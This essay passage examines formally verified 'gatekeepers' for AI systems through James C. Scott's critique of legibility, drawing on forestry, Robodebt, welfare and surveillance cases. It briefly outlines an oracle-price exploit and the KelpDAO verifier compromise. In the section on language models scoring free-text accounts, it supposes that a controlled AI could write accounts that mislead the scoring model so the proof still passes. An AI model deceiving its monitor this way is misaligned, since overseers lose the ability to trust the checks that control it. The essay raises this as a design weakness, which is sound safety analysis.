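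Balancer's money was inside the system that people could verify, but many contracts depend on facts outside it, such as the price of a share or whether it rained. Contracts get these facts from an *oracle*, a service that puts outside data on the blockchain. Suppose a lending contract allows loans of up to 80% of the value of the tokens that a borrower deposits. A verifier can prove that the contract never lends more than 80% of the value *at the reported price*. If the oracle reports $10 for a token that sells for $1, a borrower can deposit 1,000 tokens worth $1,000, borrow $8,000 and never repay it. The lenders then lose $7,000, even though the proof is still valid.

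KelpDAO lost far more in this way on 18 April 2026. Its contract released tokens on Ethereum when an outside verifier authenticated a message about tokens on another blockchain. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), an attacker compromised the only verifier KelpDAO had configured for that route, and the contract released $292m worth of tokens. The contract had no bug and worked as designed.

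Requiring two of three verifiers to agree would have made the attack harder. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of a false message would fall from 1% to about 0.03%. But if the three used the same software or staff, an attacker could exploit one weakness in all of them.

Nethermind, which sells machine-checked proofs and admits that its view is "not disinterested", estimates that around 80% of one year's losses began outside the contracts, for instance with stolen keys or people being tricked into handing over access. The estimate is more credible because it counts against the company's own product. A proof about code could not cover these losses, just as it could not cover the attacks that ARIA excludes from "pure cyber".

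In finance, practice followed the model from the start because people had to move their dealings into the software to use it. Smart contracts have no means of interviewing borrowers, checking with their employers or taking them to court, so they usually require a deposit worth more than the loan. This protects lenders as long as the deposit is priced correctly, and it is convenient for traders who already own tokens. But someone with no savings who needs £5,000 for a van to start work cannot borrow this way, although a bank manager who knew them might agree to the loan.

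## Seeing Like a State and the objection from legibility

A bank manager who lends a customer the price of a van because she has watched him work for ten years relies on knowledge that isn't in her ledgers. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which discusses tax maps, planned cities and collective farms, argues that modern governments have often destroyed such knowledge while trying to improve people's lives, and that this helped cause some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century. The objection from legibility is that people who want guarantees from AI gatekeepers will rearrange society to fit the gatekeepers' categories, as Scott's officials rearranged it to fit theirs.

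### What a distant administrator can read

Scott begins with the difficulty of ruling people from far away. A king in early modern Europe who wanted taxes and soldiers had little idea how many subjects he had, what they owned or who farmed which field. Units of measurement also varied from place to place. According to Scott, a pint was 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil, so an official could not compare how much wine two villages reported.

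*Legibility* is Scott's term for how well a society's arrangement lets a distant administrator understand, count and direct it. Governments increased legibility by imposing standard weights and measures, permanent surnames, population registers and land maps that showed one owner for each plot. Scott calls these devices *simplifications* because they keep only the few facts officials need.

Scott compares simplifications to abridged maps, and adds that a state can use its power to make the world match the map. Suppose one family ploughs a field, the whole village grazes animals on the stubble after the harvest, and the poorest households gather the fallen grain. The tax map names the family as the owner. Once the courts accept the map as proof of ownership, the family can fence the field and keep everyone else out, so a map that was wrong when it was drawn becomes accurate. Agre's library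 changed in the same way when it installed a theft detector.

### A forest planted to fit its tables

Scott opens the book with scientific forestry, which officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The rulers depended on income from timber and firewood and wanted to know how much wood a forest would yield each year. Their accounts covered almost none of the forest's many other uses to villagers, who fed leaves to their animals, ate the fruit, made fences from the branches, and used bark and roots for medicine and tanning.

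An early method was to divide the forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow, and fell one plot a year. The results were poor, partly because the plots held unequal amounts of wood. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann then devised a way to count trees. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk. Each assistant knew how many nails he had started with, so subtracting the nails left over gave the number of trees of each size. Foresters combined such counts with tables for a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

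The tables worked better if real trees resembled the standard one, so the foresters changed the forest. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Spruce and pine replaced woods that had been mostly broadleaf. Crews with little training could now plant and fell trees by following standard instructions. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had got from the old forest.

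The first spruce grew very well because, according to Scott, they were using up soil that the old forest had built over a long time. The damage became obvious only roughly a century after planting began, once foresters had planted a second generation. With fewer kinds of plants, insects and fungi, the soil grew poorer. Storms and pests did more harm because the trees were all the same age and species. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

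Foresters tried to put back some of what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies they had raised, which schoolchildren helped look after.

Scott adds that Germans coined the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) for the worst cases. This is weaker evidence than Plochmann's figure, because the word became common only in the 1980s, when scientists and journalists were mainly worried about air pollution. Scott uses the forest mostly as a parable about people who isolate one valuable thing in a system they do not understand.

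The parable fits gatekeepers well because the model's failure took so long to appear. Suppose a gatekeeper had approved each year's felling from the foresters' tables, and a runtime monitor had compared every harvest with the prediction. The monitor would have raised no alarm for most of a century, because the harvests were good. To detect the problem sooner, it would have needed to measure the soil, which the model left out.

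### Knowledge from practice

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical skill that people acquire by dealing with a particular place, trade or group of people. One of his examples is the advice that Native Americans are said to have given European settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac would give a date, but the right date depends on that year's weather and on how far north or how high up the field is, which also affect when the oak leaves grow.

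This piece of mētis would be easy to formalise. A gatekeeper for a planting robot could require oak leaves to be at least 15 mm long before planting. Other mētis is hard to formalise, such as an experienced nurse's ability to see that a patient is about to get worse when she cannot explain how she knows. Even the rule about leaves needs someone to notice that a late frost is coming and decide to wait.

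Scott thinks that formal procedures work only because people keep supplementing them. His evidence includes the *work-to-rule*, a protest in which employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more. In a long dispute at the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar, workers dropped the quicker methods they had developed and went back to the engineers' written procedures, knowing this would slow production and lower quality.

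An AI system behind a fail-closed gatekeeper always works to rule. It cannot use a quicker method it discovers if the gatekeeper's formal model does not cover that method. This does little harm while people nearby can still improvise, but much more if the company has replaced them.

Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes Scott's view as "fundamentally anti-authoritarian". On this reading, the danger comes from officials who can override everyone else's knowledge, not from science itself. This matters for gatekeepers because a model that engineers use to advise farmers is far less dangerous than one that farmers must obey.

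### Scott's four conditions

Scott treats simplifying society as a normal part of government. Officials need legible records to vaccinate a population or run schools as much as to round up a minority. He argues that the worst disasters happened where four things combined: an administrative ordering of nature and society, a "high-modernist" ideology, an authoritarian state willing and able to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist.

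A gatekeeper needs **administrative ordering** because a verifier can check a proof only about states, actions and harms that somebody has defined. Narrow gatekeepers may need very little of it. A gate on a water tank, for example, imposes order only on the water and a valve.

Scott uses "high modernism" to mean excessive confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. According to Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State*, he saw it as a kind of faith that borrowed the authority of science, and found it on both sides in the economic planning of the First World War. Dalrymple's 2022 plan for a model of nearly everything had some of this confidence, but the later work has less. Ammann excludes chatbots and situations that depend on individual behaviour, and the makers of a model with Knightian uncertainty have to state what they don't know.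 Scott's planners had no habit of stating such limits. The confidence could still return later, for instance in a manager who buys a certified product without reading its assumptions.

**A coercive state.** ARIA funds research and cannot force anyone to use a gatekeeper. A law could, and Tegmark has proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Imposing a gatekeeper also takes less force than Scott's officials used. Between 1973 and 1976 Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, which took officials, trucks and often violence. If a benefits office pays out only through a gated AI, a claimant whose case does not fit its model goes unpaid without anyone having to visit them.

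**A weak civil society.** Democracies have courts, newspapers and elections, which did stop Robodebt, but only after several years. The people it harmed were poor, scattered and often unsure whether they owed the money. People harmed by a gatekeeper could be in a similar position, particularly if nobody tells them that a gatekeeper made the decision.

Taken strictly, Scott's theory gives reason to expect that gatekeepers in a democracy would cause losses like those in his forest example, which required only a scheme for ordering the forest and an owner with the power to impose it. It does not predict anything as severe as the Soviet famine that followed collectivisation.

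### A veto is not a plan

Defenders of gatekeepers can point to several differences from the schemes Scott described, including that his planners decided what people should do, while a gatekeeper only forbids certain actions. A speed limit restricts how fast someone drives to the coast, but the driver still chooses the route, the time and whether to go.

A veto can nevertheless push everyone towards the same choice. Suppose a gatekeeper lets an AI manage a plot of forest only if the plot will provably yield at least 800 cubic metres of timber when felled. These figures are invented:

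| | Range in the model | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce in rows | 900 to 1,100 m³ | 1,000 m³ | allowed |
| Mixed woodland | 600 to 1,400 m³ | 1,000 m³ | blocked |

Mixed woodland yields as much on average as spruce, but its yield is harder to predict, so its lower bound is lower. An owner who wants the AI's help therefore has to plant spruce, even though nobody planned a spruce forest and the specification does not mention spruce. A gatekeeper that checks the worst case will tend to favour whatever people can model precisely. If the soil then declines and yields fall by 25%, the range for spruce becomes 675 to 825, and most plots will miss the target that justified planting them.

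A better specification would help. The owner could set the limit for the whole estate, where good and bad plots partly offset each other, or add a requirement about soil. But someone has to know that soil matters to write that requirement, and the eighteenth-century foresters didn't know that.

Another difference is that a gatekeeper's specification is open to inspection. Peasants could hardly audit a tax map, whereas Dalrymple wants domain experts to read and challenge the model. Scott worried about making citizens' lives legible to officials, but ARIA's researchers use the word for making the work of machines legible to citizens, or at least to their experts. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for software that keeps the work of large groups of AI agents legible enough for a small team of people to review.

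That is an advantage over both a tax office and a neural network. But making a machine's work legible often requires legible facts about people too. To check that an AI allocates home care fairly, an auditor needs a record of each person's needs, and somebody has to decide which needs to record.

A gatekeeper may also cover only one plant or one network. If 100 water companies each model their own pipes, a mistake in one model harms only that company's customers, and engineers can compare that model with the others. By contrast, the reforms Scott describes replaced many local arrangements with one.

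Separate gatekeepers may still come to share one set of categories, because reusing a model takes less work than writing one. Ammann hopes to develop a "meta-ontology", a common mathematical foundation for expressing and combining many modelling languages. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases. A common foundation need not standardise content, since two hospitals can use the same database software and record different things. Common modules would standardise content, because if one hospital has already built and certified a triage model with two categories of patient, another can import the model and its categories in an afternoon.

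Ammann also wants organisations to be able to use each other's certificates, so that a regulator can accept a supplier's proof or one team can build on another's. This requires both sides to mean the same thing by "urgent" or "harm".

Forestry offers a precedent for this kind of spread. Vandergeest and Peluso found that the networks of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) did more to spread and standardise professional forestry in Asia than the Europe-centred colonial networks had. The FAO dominated these networks in the 1950s and 1960s, and many former colonial foresters joined it. Foresters in newly independent countries thus shared methods through conferences, training and advice as well as through state power. Modellers who share a library of certified components could spread and standardise their methods in a similar way, even with the best intentions.

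### Living in the designers' utopia

Ali Alkhatib, then at the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, used Scott's ideas in *To Live in their Utopia* (2021) to explain why large algorithmic systems keep producing absurd and harmful results. Other researchers had explained particular errors, for instance by pointing to unrepresentative data. Alkhatib thought these explanations missed a pattern common to the errors, in which designers build a simplified picture of the world and an institution gives it power over people, who then have to live as if it were accurate.

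His examples include models that ignore transgender identity. He writes that such systems require trans people to "somehow shed an identity they can't". More training data would not solve this if the model has only two gender categories and a person must fit one of them to get through a door or receive a payment.

VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021) reports that Alkhatib followed Scott's analysis of states closely. He warned of harms including a computational reordering of society and a weakened civil society. His blog post *Utopia and loose threads* refers to his earlier essay on "digital forests", which used Scott's account of forestry to describe what algorithms do.

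The paper argues by analogy, so it is better evidence for how the harm occurs than for how often. Alkhatib's remedy is to deny such systems power, which applies awkwardly to gatekeepers because people build them to limit the power of another AI system. A gatekeeper that stops an AI from flooding a town limits the AI's power, but one that decides whether an AI may approve a pension also has power over the pensioner.

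Formal specifications have one advantage over the systems Alkhatib criticises. A neural network's categories may be impossible to find, whereas a trans person's lawyer can point to the line in a specification that allows only two values for sex. The lawyer still needs a court or an official who can order the line changed.

### What Scott leaves out

Historians have objected that people often want to be registered. Keith Breckenridge and Simon Szreter (2012) edited *Registration and Recognition*, a collection of studies from many countries and periods, to correct the view that states register people mainly to control them. Registration also gives people legal recognition. English parishes began recording baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538, and people could later use the entries to prove a claim to an inheritance or poor relief. Today a girl without a birth certificate may be unable to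 prove that she is too young to marry.

Scott had conceded much of this when he called legibility an ordinary tool of government that also supports citizenship and welfare. But his case studies are about schemes that failed, so they cannot show how often legibility does good. Robodebt supports both sides. The department harmed people by applying a crude formula to annual totals, but those people needed a more detailed record, and the ones best able to defend themselves still had payslips for each fortnight.

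A gatekeeper could protect people in the same way. Suppose a specification prohibits a care agency's AI from leaving a registered client without a visit for more than 24 hours. A client who gets no visit can point to the rule and the log. Someone who had relied on a kind manager's judgement would have less to point to once the manager left. The rule would not protect an elderly man whom nobody has registered.

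The anthropologist James Ferguson made a related point in his 2005 article *Seeing Like an Oil Company*. Preserved Stories notes that he admired the clarity of Scott's idea but doubted that it described how global companies now operate in Africa. An oil company can secure a small area around its wells, bring in what it needs and ignore everyone outside the fence, without mapping and reorganising the whole country. Gatekeepers could produce a similar pattern. Insurers might cover certified hospitals in rich cities, while rural clinics that nobody has modelled pay more or go without AI. The rural patients would then suffer from neglect, which Scott's theory barely covers.

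Scott also thought that markets standardise. He wrote that large companies simplify as states do, except that for companies simplification has to be profitable. In one of his examples, plant breeders developed firm tomatoes that ripen at the same time so that machines could pick them. This is a clear case of what Floridi calls enveloping, and it happened without any government ordering people to eat the tomatoes.

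A credit score that a private company keeps secret may already have replaced the bank manager who knows her customers. A gatekeeper with a published specification would lose the manager's knowledge of her customers, but it would be easier to challenge than the secret score.

### Can AI read what forms leave out?

The officials Scott describes standardised people partly because nobody could read millions of individual accounts. Language models can read that many, and if an AI can understand what a patient, farmer or tenant says in their own words, perhaps institutions no longer need to force people into standard categories.

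Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, make the most careful case for this. They distinguish *thin* descriptions, which are standardised and usually numerical, from *thick* ones, which include enough context to convey what something means to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the second term famous. A music service can record how often a listener skips songs, but not whether she is working or entertaining friends. A hospital tracks length of stay and readmissions, although health also involves family, work and mood. Kommers and colleagues argue that until now institutions could operate on a large scale only with thin descriptions, because thick ones required trained people to write and interpret them. Language models could do part of that work.

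Their most concrete proposal builds on *qualitative coding*. For example, a social scientist who studies distress in online posts writes a detailed description, or code, of how people punctuate when they are enraged, and assistants score each post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Normally an expert has to write a new code for each study. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a language model could write a suitable code for each situation as it arises, with people checking a sample.

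In the triage example, this would be a clear improvement. The daughter could say that her father is "not himself", the nurse could write it down in those words, and a language model could score it as a possible sign of danger. Neither would have to learn the software's vocabulary, because the standardisation would happen after the conversation instead of during it.

The legibility problem would remain, because a proof still applies only to formal objects. A verifier can check that every patient with a score of 2 or more sees a doctor within an hour, but it cannot check a claim that a patient is "not himself", and its proof would hold even if the scores were wrong. Writing new codes for each case makes verification harder. If the model writes one code for confused elderly patients and another for children with fevers, a score of 2 may indicate grave danger in one group and mild concern in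 the other, yet a rule with a single threshold would treat them alike.

The hospital could test the scores against what later happened to patients. To be 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than one in a hundred patients in danger, it would need about 300 such patients even if the AI missed none of them, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. It would also need a reliable way to decide afterwards who had been in danger. The result would hold only for similar patients whose nurses write notes in a similar way. If relatives learned that certain phrases bring a doctor sooner, the hospital would have to test again.

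Critics of standardisation may overlook a further problem with replacing a crude box that anyone can inspect. Gatekeepers appeal to engineers because people have to trust only a small checker and a readable model, while the powerful AI stays outside. If a language model turns conversations into scores, people also have to trust that model, which reads more subtly than the box but which nobody can inspect. If it misreads an account, or if the AI under control learns to write accounts that mislead it, the proof still goes through.

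Kommers and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. They note that a system might claim to free people from standardisation "only to make such standardization harder to discern". They also concede that a state could use the same ability to read personal accounts for repression, and that measuring people's meanings can change them. Their position paper reports no experiment, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a hospital or a welfare office.

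A more ambitious idea is to let the rules vary. A government could state the purpose of a rule, and AI could write a version suited to each town or school after talking to the people there. This would answer Scott's complaint more directly than better reading does. But each version would be a different specification that people would have to check. If a country had 20,000 schools and each audit took one day, the audits would take about 90 person-years at 220 working days a year, and auditors would have to repeat them whenever the versions changed. They could use AI to cut that time, but they would then rely on AI to judge what AI had written.

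### What official records keep of public objections

Even an AI that understood every objection would be of little use if the institution had no place for those objections. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined how American public bodies recorded public input on three algorithmic or surveillance systems. They read 22 documents, including contracts, reports, ordinances and minutes, and coded whether members of the public appeared as speakers, what words described their input, how officials justified decisions, and where in each document the public appeared. They also looked for claims people had made elsewhere that were missing from the official record.

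Since August 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls a hotline. In its published FAQ, the county describes community engagement as a priority and counts six meetings. But the stakeholders listed in an evaluation are agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists affected families as participants. Researchers who interviewed such families had heard the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The documents include questions about data sharing but not that objection.

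Pandey and Saxena also cite an independent analysis of the tool that is relevant to mētis. It found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which cases went forward, and that staff using their own judgement reduced the disparity to 9%. A gatekeeper that required staff to follow the score would have prevented that correction.

Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it, but the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

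Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the *legibility trap*. Institutions can account only for what they have recorded, and they choose the categories for recording it before anyone speaks. The objections that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, tend to fall outside those categories. More careful note-taking does not help if the categories stay the same.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, without reporting how often they had agreed. All three cases are American and involve organised opposition. For the Detroit meeting, they relied on a local radio station's report, so the case is weaker evidence of how the council's own minutes recorded Petty. A council may also understand an objection and still vote against it. The Allegheny case is more convincing because the objection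 never appeared in the official documents.

The finding matters for gatekeepers because a specification is also an official document with fixed categories. A specification can easily express refusal, since a limit that no controller can meet will keep the AI switched off. But if officials ask residents whether the acceptable risk should be one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, they are not asking whether it should be zero.

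Oakland, California, did better. Its ordinance requires the city council to consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission before approving surveillance technology, and to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute its partial success to four features: the law established the power to refuse before any consultation, the oversight body was independent of the police, the institution bore the burden of proof, and the police had to account for their use of the technology every year. The burden of proof works as it does in a fail-closed gatekeeper, except that the police bear it.

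Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office withheld documents the commission had requested. Oversight of an open specification would be similarly difficult if the only people with time to read it worked for its author.

### ARIA's attempts to ask people

The researchers who design gatekeepers know that specifications involve choices about other people's lives. In October 2024, Dalrymple issued a call for proposals on "sociotechnical integration", and ARIA set aside £3.4m for it, about 6% of the programme's £59m. ARIA then funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy. In February 2025, ARIA invited proposals for software that people and AI would use to write and review models together.

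In her thesis, Ammann wants this software to help people state their goals and assumptions, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several people (*elicitation*). It should also find hidden assumptions and unusual cases that might show a specification to be wrong (*auditing*).

Showing people unusual cases is a promising way to elicit mētis, because people can often judge a case without being able to state a rule. A nurse who could not define an urgent patient might look at 50 plans that the triage model allows and say that the old man in the twelfth plan should not be waiting. The modellers could then ask what she had noticed and add an "unclear" category. This method would fail for harms that take years to appear. The villagers around a German forest could have told the foresters about fodder and medicine, but perhaps not what would happen to the soil.

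Ammann also wants ways for diverse groups to discuss acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining solutions for combining their preferences. The best-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of each side's gains compared with having no agreement. The agreement chosen therefore depends on what each side would get if the talks failed.

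Suppose a company wants to open a depot where an AI schedules the lorries, and a gatekeeper will enforce a limit of $r$ hours of night traffic. On some agreed scale, the depot is worth $2 + r$ to the company and $6 - r$ to the residents, who gain jobs but lose sleep. If the residents can refuse the depot, both sides get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution then maximises

$$(2 + r)(6 - r),$$

which gives $r = 2$ and a gain of 4 for each side. Now suppose that the company can open the depot without consent and run lorries for six hours a night. Without a deal it gets 8 and the residents get nothing. Reducing the hours would make the company worse off, so the "agreement" stays at six hours.

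The verifier would enforce either limit equally well. ARIA's teams can improve how the two sides talk and how the software records what they want, but only a law like Oakland's can give the residents the right to refuse.
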